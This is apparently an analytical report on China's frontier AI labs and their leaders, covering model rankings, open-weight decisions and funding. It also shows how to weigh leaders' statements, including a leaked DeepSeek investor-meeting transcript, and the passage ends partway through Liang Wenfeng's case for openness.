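# Chinese frontier AI labs and the worldview of their leaders: how strategic outlook shapes AI development priorities

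## Which companies are China's frontier AI labs, and who runs them?

A frontier lab is a company or team that trains general-purpose AI models close to the best in the world. China has at least seven. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) and MiniMax are young companies that do little besides AI. The other three are teams at large internet companies: Alibaba's Qwen, ByteDance's Seed (which builds the Doubao models) and Tencent's Hunyuan. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, most of the seven let anyone download at least some of their strongest models.

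The field took shape after October 2022, when the US government restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them, and November, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Many Chinese labs started by building on Llama, a model published by Meta, according to *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI. They soon had their own designs. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released R1, a model that reasons in steps before it answers. Its quality and efficiency startled investors, and the chipmaker Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss in market value of any company in US stock market history. Baidu, a search company that had kept its models closed, later began to publish some of its flagship models.

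### The basic terms

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts. A lab that publishes these numbers has released an *open-weight* model. Anyone with enough hardware can run, study and modify it, and the lab cannot take it back. Chinese speakers usually call this open source, but People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) explains that in AI the phrase mainly means open weights. Outsiders can use a *closed* model only through the developer's app or its API, a paid interface that lets other software send requests. Developers charge for API use by the *token*, a small piece of text.

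*Compute* is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that labs need to train and run models. *Scaling* means improving models by using more compute, data and parameters. The largest Chinese models now have between two and three trillion parameters. MiniMax says its M4 model has 2.74 trillion, of which only 66 billion are active for any one token. This design, known as a mixture of experts, saves compute by splitting part of the model into many specialised blocks and sending each token through only a few of them.

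*Export controls* are government rules that restrict the sale or remote use of advanced chips and other technology abroad. *Distillation* means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is a cheaper way to gain some of the stronger model's abilities. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do most human intellectual work. Several of the leaders below say AGI is their goal, but they do not all define it the same way.

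### The labs and their leaders

| Lab | Who leads it | Owners and funding | Main income | Leading models, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, founder; studied engineering at Zhejiang University and co-founded the hedge fund High-Flyer | Private; grew on High-Flyer's money, now raising outside capital | API fees | V4-Pro (August) and V4.1-Flash (September) |
| Moonshot AI | Yang Zhilin, founder and chief executive; Tsinghua graduate with a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon | Private; backers include Alibaba and Tencent | Subscriptions to its Kimi assistant, API fees | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October), open weights |
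| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Tang Jie, Tsinghua professor and founding scientist, with Zhang Peng as chief executive | Listed in Hong Kong since January 2026; early backers include state funds | Models for businesses and public bodies, API fees, coding subscriptions | GLM-5.4; its predecessor GLM-5.3 has open weights |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie, founder and chief executive; formerly of the computer-vision firm SenseTime | Listed in Hong Kong since January 2026 | Consumer apps, API fees | M4 (December), open weights planned |
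| Alibaba (Qwen) | Liu Dayiheng, under the group's chief executive Eddie Wu | Listed in New York and Hong Kong | Online shopping, cloud computing | Qwen4-Max (November), closed |
| ByteDance (Seed) | Wu Yonghui, a former Google researcher who took over Seed's research in early 2025 | Private | Advertising and shopping on its video apps | Doubao family, including the light Doubao 2.1 Lite (October) |
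| Tencent (Hunyuan) | Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who became chief AI scientist in December 2025 | Listed in Hong Kong | Games, advertising, payments, cloud computing | Hunyuan family |

The people in the second column differ in how much power they have. Liang, Yang and Yan founded the companies they run, so their convictions can become company policy fairly directly. Liu, Wu Yonghui and Yao are researchers in charge of models at much larger companies, where their superiors may decide whether to publish a flagship model. Zhipu falls between the two, with a founding scientist who speaks for its research and a chief executive who answers to shareholders.

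Of these labs, Alibaba's has changed leaders most recently. Lin Junyang, for years the public face of Qwen, said goodbye to the team on 4 March 2026. The Chinese technology outlet Zimubang (字母榜) describes the succession in *Qwen新1号位首次亮相，刘大一恒能否顶住压力？* (2026). Zhou Jingren, the chief technology officer of Alibaba's cloud business, stood in for Lin. Alibaba then merged its model unit with another laboratory to form Token Foundry, a division that reports directly to Eddie Wu. On 22 September, Liu Dayiheng appeared at the company's annual cloud conference as the new head of Qwen. He had joined Alibaba in 2021 and had been running much of Qwen's training work since Lin left. Two employees confirmed his appointment to The Information, which reported it in *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team*. In late November, according to TechNode's *Alibaba denies Qwen post-training chief's departure, plans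 lawsuit over rumor* (2026), Alibaba denied that Zhou Hao, who heads the later stages of Qwen's training, had left, and said it would sue the online publisher behind the story. Lin's statements about AI from before March are therefore poor evidence of what Qwen's present leadership thinks.

Some of the labs own stakes in their rivals. Alibaba and Tencent build their own models and have also invested in Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax. Tencent is now backing DeepSeek too, in a funding round of at least $12 billion. The round's final size was still unsettled in October, when *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) collected the press reports.

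The internet companies can pay for AI out of their other businesses, but the start-ups have to sell access to their models or find investors. The start-ups' prices vary widely. DeepSeek charges $0.60 per million output tokens for V4.1-Flash at off-peak hours and twice that at peak, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026). MiniMax charges $3.10 for M4, and Moonshot charges $10 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the software developer Willison (2026) found that Moonshot's price was the same as that of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Some of these companies choose to keep their prices low, but Moonshot, which had the strongest open model on the market that month, chose not to.

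Companies from other parts of the technology industry are joining the race to build AI models. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* names three: Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars; Meituan, a food-delivery company; and miHoYo, a games studio. In early August, Chinese developers including Xiaomi and the Shanghai start-up StepFun made eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers choose among many companies' models, according to Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for global developers*, an article in the state-run Global Times.

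### How far behind the best American models are they?

The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis combines nine sets of tasks, covering office work, coding, science and general knowledge, into a single Intelligence Index. In December, its page *MiniMax-M4* gave the new model a score of 47, tied with Kimi K3.1 Pro for the best Chinese model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold all of the top ten places, and the lowest score among those ten is 51, according to *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The commentary puts the January gap between the best American and Chinese models at only four points.

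Much of the jump from four points to eighteen comes from a change in the test. On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced its index with a fifth version, which gives 60% of its weight to evaluations whose questions or answers are private. Kimi K3.1 Pro had come out four days earlier, so it received a score on both versions.

| Model | Developer | Old index | New index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 | 58 |
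| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 53 | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 53 | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 55 | 46 |

Moonshot's gap to the leader grew from 3 points to 12 within a week, though its model had not changed. Older Chinese models fell much further. MiniMax's M3 had 44 points in June, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026), but has 19 on the new index, according to ITHome's (IT之家) *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026).

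One explanation is that the Chinese labs had tuned their models to public tests, and that private questions exposed this. Another is that the new index gives more weight to work at which American models really are stronger, such as scientific research. The results are consistent with both explanations. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks already included in the old index, and beat every American model. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which was new and consists of research tasks in the same kind of setting, it scored 34% against 63% for GPT-6 Astra. That difference is a reason to suspect tuning, though the second test also requires scientific knowledge that the first does not. Google's model also lost ground when the index changed, so the effect is not limited to Chinese models.

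Changes since October are easier to interpret because the test has stayed nearly the same. In about six weeks, the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one, so that part of the gap reflects a real difference in progress.

Low prices no longer reliably make up for Chinese models' lower scores. A model that needs many more tokens to finish a job can cost more than one with a higher list price, so Artificial Analysis also calculates the cost of an average task. M4 costs $1.74 per task. Huxiu reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.4 scores 42 points and costs $5.08, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scores 57 and costs $1.01. Chinese models are still popular. They processed 119.1 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week of 9 to 15 November and had led the marketplace for 29 weeks running, according to People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. However, OpenRouter attracts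 developers who shop around, and its figures exclude customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

The ranking of the Chinese labs changes every few months. Zhipu had the top open-weight model in June, and Moonshot had it in October. MiniMax may soon share the position. Artificial Analysis still lists its M4 model as closed, but *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (Mo, 2026) reported at the launch that the company plans to publish the weights within weeks.

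### What the leaders' beliefs might explain

Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its API on 23 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November. It also said it had cut hacking data from the model before releasing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The weights were public by 5 November (TechNode, 2026, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*). MiniMax began selling M4 in December and postponed releasing its weights.

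Alibaba, by contrast, withheld the weights of its top model, Qwen4-Max, when it launched the model in November (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). In August it had published the weights of the predecessor, Qwen3.8-Max, the first model in its top "Max" line that it had ever opened. The Qwen4-Max launch post promised open versions of smaller Qwen4 models but did not mention the Max weights, according to a summary on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR (2026).

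It is hard to tell how much a leader's beliefs influence a lab's decision to open its weights or delay a release. Alibaba's reversal came less than two months after Liu Dayiheng's appointment, so it may reflect a change of outlook. But the company also had a costly new flagship to sell, and commercial need would have been reason enough. Other explanations give leaders' beliefs an even smaller role. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst whom Zhang interviewed, thinks American chip restrictions pushed Chinese firms away from expensive closed systems and towards efficiency and open source. Stanford HAI says the Chinese government's support played a substantial part, though not the only one, in the rise of open-weight models.

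All seven labs face the same American export controls and the same government in Beijing. Those pressures can explain what the labs have in common, but they explain less well why Moonshot published its best model in the same month that Alibaba withheld its own, unless they affect a start-up differently from a company with a cloud business to protect. No one can judge how much the beliefs of Yang Zhilin, Eddie Wu or Liu Dayiheng explain without first allowing for that difference.

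## How can outsiders know what these leaders think?

Most of what outsiders know about the leaders' beliefs comes from the leaders' own statements, usually made in Chinese to people whose money, labour or goodwill they needed. A founder talks differently to investors, to students and on a stage shared with competitors, so judging a statement requires knowing who was listening and what the speaker wanted from them. Documents and actions help to check these statements, but most could be explained by more than one motive.

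### Interviews and speeches

The leaders explain their views most fully in long interviews with the Chinese business press. Waves (暗涌), part of the technology site 36Kr, interviewed Liang Wenfeng in May 2023 and July 2024. In *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”*, Yao (姚, 2026) calls the two conversations the most complete public text for understanding him. LatePost (晚点) and several podcasts have run long interviews with leaders of the other labs.

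A good interviewer can press a leader for an answer. In 2024 the Waves reporter pointed out that OpenAI and the French company Mistral had both moved from open to closed models, and asked whether DeepSeek would do the same. "We will not change to closed source," Liang replied, in the English version published by the American newsletter ChinaTalk as *Deepseek*. Because the promise is dated, anyone can compare it with later releases. Liang also said he had no short-term plans to raise money. By May 2026 he was addressing investors. This didn't break his word, but a reader who had taken his remark about the short term as a principle would have misread him.

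Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, was funding DeepSeek in 2024, so he had no outside investors to please, but he did need researchers. He told Waves that the company's team was its protection against rivals, and that publishing its work earned respect and made the company attractive. The interview therefore also served as a job advertisement. The reporter, who admired Liang, introduced him as a technological idealist who puts right and wrong before profit and loss, but Liang did not describe himself that way.

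Conferences let readers compare several leaders' answers to the same questions. On 10 January 2026, Tsinghua University and Zhipu hosted the AGI-Next summit in Beijing. The speakers included Tang Jie, Yang Zhilin, Yao Shunyu and Lin Junyang, who still led Qwen's technical work at the time. They were speaking alongside rivals, and Tang also had new shareholders to consider because Zhipu had just listed in Hong Kong. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* reports that when the moderator asked Lin about Qwen's future position, he said that in theory he could not comment directly on company strategy. An employee can speak sincerely at such an event and still reveal little about what the employer will do. DeepSeek did not attend. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* says it was busy with a new model.

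### Documents and conduct

Zhipu and MiniMax had to publish prospectuses before they listed in Hong Kong. DeepSeek and Moonshot are private and have not had to. Directors can face penalties for false statements in a prospectus, so these documents are the most dependable source on revenue, research spending, large customers and plans for the money raised. They are poor evidence of what leaders believe, because lawyers and bankers help write them for investors and regulators. The long lists of risks exist largely to protect the company from lawsuits, so a warning that AI could do harm does not show that the founder worries about it.

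Labs write technical reports for other researchers, who can try to reproduce the work. The 53-page report on DeepSeek's V3 model lists Liang as an author, as Xinmin Weekly (2025) noted. This fits the Waves reporter's description of a founder who reads papers, writes code and joins group discussions every day. Outsiders can learn from a technical report what a lab chose to work on, but seldom its reasons for choosing it.

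Journalists also misuse the numbers in these reports. Xinmin Weekly compared V3's training cost of $5.576 million with $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o. DeepSeek's figure covers only the final training run, not the earlier research and experiments, and OpenAI has not published a figure. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how frugal Liang is.

Company policies include licences, mission statements and safety frameworks (published rules for testing for dangerous capabilities before release). A licence commits a company more firmly than a mission statement or safety framework. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which permanently lets anyone use, change and sell the model, whereas a company can rewrite a safety framework whenever it likes. Omissions from a policy are harder to interpret. ChinaTalk noted in 2024 that DeepSeek's mission statement described exploring AGI with curiosity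 but did not mention safety. This shows how the company chose to present itself, but not whether Liang thought about the dangers.

A company's actions are the hardest evidence to fake, but they usually have more than one possible explanation. A week after R1's release, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Yao points out that a company with that much new traffic could have added advertising and subscriptions, or become less open. DeepSeek had released R1 with open weights and at a low price, $2.19 per million output tokens, and in the leaked transcript of May 2026 Liang says it made no effort to make money from its new users. Quick profit is therefore unlikely to have been Liang's main aim. But he could have been motivated by a belief in cheap AI for everyone, limited by a shortage of staff and chips, or planning to earn more later.

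### The translators

Readers without Chinese depend on a few translators. ChinaTalk and Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, translated AGI-Next into English. Momentum Works, a consultancy in Singapore, translated part of the May 2026 transcript in its newsletter The Low Down. Cosmia Nebula, a volunteer, translated the first Waves interview as *The Madness of High-Flyer*. In that interview, Yu (于, 2023) reported that DeepSeek was already aiming for human-level AI.

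Translators tend to choose leaders whose models have already succeeded. ChinaTalk published a translation of Liang's July 2024 interview some months later, after a DeepSeek model had beaten OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning tests. A leader whose models get less attention abroad may have said just as much in Chinese, but English readers will know less of it.

Editors then decide what to keep. Cyber Zen Heart (赛博禅心), a well-known Chinese technology account, released a 40-page transcript of AGI-Next. ChinaTalk translated it, cut the discussion by half, and told readers to expect material on relations with the United States, open and closed models, and business. Yang Zhilin's talk, which was full of formulas, became a short summary. One of the few things left in the summary is a line that giving up AGI would mean giving up the upper bound of human civilisation. Yang was quoting a conversation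 with Kimi, his company's AI model. He evidently liked the answer, but it is weaker evidence of his beliefs than a sentence of his own.

Small differences in wording can change an argument. In ChinaTalk's version of Tang's speech, the gap between Chinese and American models "might still be widening". Geopolitechs quotes him as saying that it "may not have narrowed", which would also be true if the gap had stayed the same. Both versions may be faithful, because Tang expresses both thoughts in ChinaTalk's longer passage, but how pessimistic he sounds depends on which one an analyst quotes.

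The Low Down's editors told readers that parts of the May 2026 transcript were sensitive, and published only selected questions and answers. They left out Liang's opening presentation, which took up about two and a half hours of the nearly four-hour meeting and contains most of what he said about open weights, prices and chips. Chinese editors also publish selections, such as 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a "best quotes" edition. Such editions favour neat sayings over the qualifications around them.

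### Where the May 2026 transcript came from

The longest text attributed to Liang is an unconfirmed record of an online meeting with investors. Yao examined the file, a 42-page PDF. According to its header, it was made from an audio file named "deepseek 0520.m4a", about 3 hours and 44 minutes long, and finished on 16 July 2026, and the original recording should be relied on in case of doubt. Yao searched Chinese and foreign sites for the recording but didn't find it.

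On 23 July, Huxiu (虎嗅网) published the full text of remarks attributed to Liang Wenfeng, *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026), with a note on its origin. According to the note, the text came from a PDF circulating online. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it, and Huxiu had not checked it against a recording. Speech-recognition software had produced the transcript, and an AI system had tidied it without separating the speakers. Huxiu warned that names, numbers and phrasing might be wrong.

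Parts of the talk had been circulating well before that. According to Yao, Bloomberg Law reported on 22 May, two days after the date on the file, that unnamed people said Liang had reaffirmed open source and the goal of AGI in at least one investor meeting. Late on 22 July, the outlet elsewhere别处发生 published 52 remarks in *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026). Its editors said they had gathered the remarks from several sources and that the wording might differ slightly from the original. The PDF spread through the industry that night, so some of the remarks may come from it.

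The best confirmation came a day later, when an institutional investor in DeepSeek told National Business Daily, a Chinese financial newspaper, that the meeting took place in May and that the content was genuine (李 and 温, 2026, *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*). DeepSeek did not answer the newspaper's questions. The South China Morning Post also noted that the company had not confirmed the document (Feng, 2026, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak*). Three months later, EconoTimes still described it as unconfirmed (*DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research*, 2026).

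The meeting very probably happened, and Liang probably said roughly what the text contains. The investor's word is limited evidence, because the institution is anonymous and benefits if the public admires DeepSeek. An attendee could also recognise the record of a four-hour meeting as genuine without having checked every figure in it.

Many readers accepted the PDF because it sounded like Liang, but Yao explains why that is weak evidence. The public already sees Liang as a modest man with an enormous goal who puts research before business, and anyone who has read the Waves interviews could write that way. The more closely a text fits this image, the less carefully people check it. Remarks that don't fit it deserve somewhat more trust, because an imitator would have had less reason to invent them. In the PDF, for example, Liang concedes that some departments now need a strict hierarchy, although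 in 2024 he had described an organisation where the division of work emerged naturally. He also tells investors that DeepSeek is a company after all and has to survive.

At the meeting, Liang was asking investors to accept low prices, free models and a long wait for profits, so he had a reason to present all three as good strategy. But he had less need to flatter them than most founders do because, according to The Low Down, he was putting up 40% of the money himself. He also expected privacy. The host asked the investors not to share screen recordings or figures such as the number of chips, so Liang may have spoken more frankly than he would on a conference stage.

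Editors have since changed the text, often without telling readers. One widely shared copy, *梁文锋四小时投资者交流会实录全文(完整版)*, adds speaker labels that the original PDF lacked. 机构调研记's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026) retells the talk in short paragraphs. The table compares three passages.

| Passage | Huxiu's copy | Copy with speaker labels | Another version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model whose price DeepSeek cut to a quarter | "DDCP" | "One of our models" | "DeepSeek V4" (机构调研记) |
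| Zhipu's open-weight releases | Seem forced | Seem forced, with Zhipu's name masked | "Not entirely the same" as DeepSeek's, with nothing about force (李 and 温) |
| What Liang describes as a concession to others | "Not open-sourcing" | "Open-sourcing" | Open-sourcing (elsewhere别处发生) |

"DDCP" is not the name of any known DeepSeek model, so the software probably misheard. "DeepSeek V4" is a sensible guess, but readers of that version cannot tell that it is a guess. The newspaper's edit is more serious because it removes Liang's criticism of a competitor. In the last row, one extra syllable reverses the meaning. The correct reading is clear from context, because Liang goes on to say that the concession pleases staff and benefits society, which only makes sense if he is talking about giving models away. Most sentences in the transcript can't be checked against their context in this way, so it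 is safer to rely on ideas that Liang develops over several paragraphs than on any single name, number or "not".

### Three errors worth working through

An English-language page on 36Kr gives DeepSeek's funding round as 500 billion yuan, while The Low Down gives 50 billion. In 李 and 温's version, Liang says that even all of the "500亿元" would not pay for training a model as large as the biggest American ones. The Chinese unit 亿 (yi) means 100 million, so 500亿 is 50 billion. The translator probably kept the 500 and turned the unit into "billion". In dollars, the lower figure is about $7 billion and the higher about $70 billion. Given the $12 billion or more reported in October, the lower figure may be out of date, but the higher one is still far too large.

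The short description on Huxiu's page says that China has computing power equal to only 20,000 H-class chips, the Nvidia generation that includes the H100. The longer summary on the same page attributes that number to DeepSeek, and the Chinese text supports the longer summary. The mistake is understandable because Liang is comparing China with the United States and uses "we" for both his country and his company. In *梁文锋四小时投资者交流会实录全文*, he says that "we" have about 20,000, that most arrived in the past month or two, and that more will come over the next few months, which are details of one company's purchases. He later says Huawei may supply more than 100,000 of its own chips to the large internet companies, so 20,000 can hardly be a national total.

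Even when attributed to the right owner, the number is uncertain. In 2024 ChinaTalk repeated the chip analyst Dylan Patel's best guess that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 chips of the same generation, while the company acknowledged only 10,000 older ones. If the transcript is right, Patel's guess was far too high. But Liang was explaining to investors why DeepSeek needed to buy more chips, so he had reason to stress how few it had, and no public record supports either his figure or Patel's.

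In The Low Down's translation, an investor asks about a coding agent "catching up to the MILES/office level". Liang replies that the "office" target is fairly certain but the "MIS" one is not. According to a translators' note, MILES and MIS refer to DeepSeek's own system for training models by reinforcement learning (trial and reward).

The Chinese text makes it unlikely that the name refers to the company's own training software, because the investor speaks of *catching up* with it. *梁文锋四小时投资者交流会实录全文* spells the name "MILES", then "MIS", then "MILOS", as one would expect if transcription software misrecognized an unfamiliar foreign word. A later investor who mentions "MILOS" also asks whether DeepSeek's next, larger model would match "O4.7", which looks like a version number of Anthropic's Opus. Anthropic also has a more powerful line called Mythos, which may be what the investors meant.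 Liang mentions a rival's large unreleased model and says DeepSeek is still well behind it.

"Office" probably stands for Opus and the three M-words for Mythos, though only the recording could settle this. If so, Liang was predicting that DeepSeek was fairly sure to match Opus at coding but might not match Mythos. In the translators' note, the prediction becomes a remark about internal software.

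### A rule for weighing what leaders say

A leader's stated belief is more credible when the leader has repeated it over years, when it puts the leader at some disadvantage, and when the company acts on it, though few statements meet all three conditions.

Liang's goal of AGI comes close. DeepSeek announced it in 2023, and Liang repeated it to Waves in 2024 and to investors in 2026. In the meantime he passed up chances to make money from DeepSeek's sudden fame. His commitment to open weights is nearly as old, and R1's licence matches it. It is less clear whether that commitment passes the test of cost, because Liang himself plays the cost down. He told Waves that publishing costs the company nothing, and in the leaked transcript he says it does not hurt revenue as long as DeepSeek keeps its profits modest. His record is good evidence that he prefers open weights, but not that he would still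 publish them if doing so became expensive.

One reason to take Tang's remark about the gap with America seriously is that, as the founding scientist of a newly listed AI company, he had little to gain commercially from telling an audience that China might be falling further behind. The remark may still have helped him as a professor who runs a laboratory, since he was also calling for more research. It would count as a settled view if he repeated it in other settings and Zhipu's spending reflected it.

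Liang's idea of "restraint" is a harder case. In the transcript, he uses the word to connect DeepSeek's low prices, its open models and its decisions not to build certain products. Yao notes that it was not a central idea in Liang's earlier interviews. DeepSeek made some of these choices before he adopted the word, so the attitude may well be real. But the claim that restraint explains DeepSeek's success rests on one unconfirmed talk to people whose patience Liang needed.

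Repetition makes a statement stronger evidence of what a leader thinks only if the leader is the one repeating it. Dozens of articles in Chinese and English quote the May 2026 transcript, but almost all of them rely on the same PDF and so count as one source. A later article adds evidence only if its writer has heard the recording, spoken to someone who was at the meeting, or obtained an answer from DeepSeek.

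## What does Liang Wenfeng believe, and how does DeepSeek act on it?

Liang Wenfeng has explained his views at length three times: to Waves in May 2023 and July 2024, and to investors in May 2026, in a talk known from a leaked transcript. Each time he said that DeepSeek existed to build AGI, that products could wait, and that the company would share its work openly. His reasons for openness differed each time, and by the 2026 talk he had begun to take outside investment.

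### A hedge fund that bought chips

Liang grew up in the 1980s in what he calls a fifth-tier city in Guangdong, where his father taught at a primary school. In the 2024 interview, which ChinaTalk translated, he recalled parents coming to the house in the 1990s and saying that studying was useless because there were so many other ways to make money. According to Yu (于), Liang was convinced by 2008, while he was still a student, that AI would change the world. After graduating, he lived in a cheap rented flat in Chengdu and tried to apply AI in one field after another until it worked in finance. A friend whose company became the drone maker DJI once tried to recruit him to build flying machines.

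High-Flyer, the hedge fund Liang co-founded in 2015, managed 100 billion yuan within six years. Its stock of chips grew from about 100 in 2015 to 1,000 in 2019 and 10,000 in 2021, far more than it needed for trading. Liang told Yu that a purely financial business could have run on only a few, and that he bought the rest mainly out of curiosity about the limits of AI. He compared it to buying a piano for a family that can afford one and is eager to play. The explanation flatters him, but the dates support it. High-Flyer built its largest cluster the year before ChatGPT came out, when few Chinese companies saw any money in language models. DeepSeek therefore inherited chips that High-Flyer had bought before the US export controls.

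DeepSeek began while the fund was struggling. TechCentral's *Liang Wenfeng built DeepSeek in the shadow of a hedge fund rout* (2025) reports that High-Flyer apologised to investors for losses about three years earlier. The fund's assets fell by more than a third from a peak of over $12 billion. Liang may have cared enough about AI to fund research in bad years, or he may have wanted a second business when the first stopped growing. In 2023 he told Yu that he probably couldn't find a commercial reason for the project even if he had to.

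Liang kept out of public view until January 2025, when state television showed him among much older officials and executives at a government symposium, according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*. By October 2026 he was 41 and the seventh-richest person in China on the Hurun list, with an estimated fortune of 280 billion yuan.

### The same goal for different reasons

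| | May 2023 | July 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why build AGI? | Curiosity about how intelligence works | China should contribute original research | Goodwill towards the world, and a wish to be useful |
| Why be open? | To keep the technology from becoming a monopoly | To earn respect, attract researchers and build an ecosystem | A company that limits its own share is likelier to succeed |
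| Outside money | Looking for funders | No short-term plans | Raising about 50 billion yuan |
| Route to AGI | Language models, then vision | No agreed roadmap, but three bets | Stages in a fixed order |
| Organisation | No performance targets | No departments or hierarchy | No performance targets, but hierarchy in some departments |

Each set of reasons suited its audience. In 2024 Waves asked why Chinese companies copied American ones, and Liang replied that the real gap between the two countries was between originality and imitation. In 2026 he faced investors who wondered how a company that gives away its models could make money, so he explained why giving them away was good strategy.

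This suggests that his preference for openness came before any particular argument for it, though it does not make him insincere. He almost admits this in the transcript, where he says he does not need to look for justifications because he was already acting this way. DeepSeek had been publishing its models for at least two years by then. He would not necessarily change course if the 2026 argument turned out to be wrong.

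Liang's promise to keep DeepSeek's models open may have weakened slightly. In 2024 he ruled out closed models. In 2026, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*, he told investors that the company was "likely" to keep its most advanced models open. That wording is weak evidence of doubt, because Liang constantly uses the Chinese word in the transcript, 可能, even about things he seems sure of. His reason is more revealing, because he says only that he can't see any necessary benefit in closing a model, so he could change his mind if he saw one.

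### Other people's money

Liang looked for outside money long before he took any. In 2023 he told Yu that he was talking to possible funders, but that venture capitalists were a poor match because they wanted to sell their stakes quickly and he wanted to do research first. A year later he told Waves that the problem was bans on advanced chips and had never been money. When he did raise money, he got terms that gave investors little power to hurry him.

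There were two rounds in 2026. The table draws mainly on Zheng (郑, 2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*.

| | First round, completed in June | Second round, registered in November |
|---|---|---|
| Total | About 51 billion yuan | 105.5 billion yuan, according to press reports |
| From Liang | About 20 billion | Almost nothing |
| From Tencent | About 10 billion | 10 billion |
| From the battery maker CATL | About 5 billion | 10 billion |
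| State-linked investors | National AI fund, about 1 billion | Include China Mobile, China Telecom and CITIC Securities |
| Votes for investors | None for those who invested through Liang's partnership, which was everyone but the national AI fund | None |

Early reports of the first round were wrong about the details. TMTPOST's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026), published two days after the investor meeting, put the round at 70 billion yuan and listed Alibaba and a state semiconductor fund among the likely lead investors. Zheng names neither as an investor.

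DeepSeek has not disclosed the size of the second round, but the company register supports the reported total. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026), the round valued DeepSeek at about 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion), and the new investors' holding vehicle owns 17.3% of the company. At that valuation, the stake would be worth about 106 billion yuan. Tencent's 10 billion yuan bought 9.57% of the vehicle, which implies a total of about 105 billion yuan.

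The vehicle also helped Liang keep control. The 31 outside investors are partners in Hangzhou Chengyan, a holding firm that owns shares in DeepSeek, and are not shareholders themselves. Liang owns 99% of the company that manages Hangzhou Chengyan, so the investors share in the profits but have no say in how the holding firm votes. ITHome puts Liang's direct and indirect stake in DeepSeek at about 67.42%. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) describes how he had kept control in the first round partly by leading the investment himself.

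DeepSeek's outside investors can complain or refuse to give it more money, but they cannot vote to make its models closed-source or put advertisements in its app. Liang's personal views therefore probably matter more at DeepSeek than a leader's views do at any lab whose head answers to a parent company or public shareholders.

Liang told the investors he would use their money mainly to buy chips, as fast as he could find them at a reasonable price, and to keep his staff. He called the team's stability the company's only core interest, and said the financing had largely removed the risk of people leaving by making their stock options worth a lot.

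The second round was larger than chip purchases alone would explain. In May Liang said that spending 20 billion yuan on chips during the year would be an outstanding result for his purchasing department. DeepSeek had already raised two and a half times that much before it raised another 105.5 billion. Supply may have improved since May, or Liang may have been planning for several years of purchases. Yicai Global also reports that DeepSeek doubled its initial target of 50 billion yuan for the round because investor demand was so strong.

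A third motive is a stock market listing. Liang opened his talk by saying the company's first few dozen employees had never thought about going public. Six months later, according to Zheng, DeepSeek had hired CITIC Securities to prepare a listing in Shanghai. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that the July leak made Liang so angry that he paused the new funding round and postponed the listing.

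Public shareholders would test Liang's independence more than his current ones do, because he couldn't choose them. He told investors that he wanted both pure research and a place on the capital markets. He said that if technical progress stopped altogether, DeepSeek could focus entirely on selling API access, which would be enough to support a listed company.

Liang also told the meeting that the government would not give him a single cent. The national AI fund invested about a billion yuan in the same round. His remark is consistent with this because an investment is not a gift, but it does not mean that DeepSeek has no state money.

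### Does restraint require open weights?

Liang's 2026 case for openness is the most elaborate he has made. Huxiu's copy of the transcript contains most of it, and the rest comes from later in the same talk. It runs as follows:

1. AI could eventually account for something like a tenth of all economic output. Liang offers the figure as an illustration.
2. No company can keep so large a prize for itself. It would meet resistance, and others would find ways to stop it.
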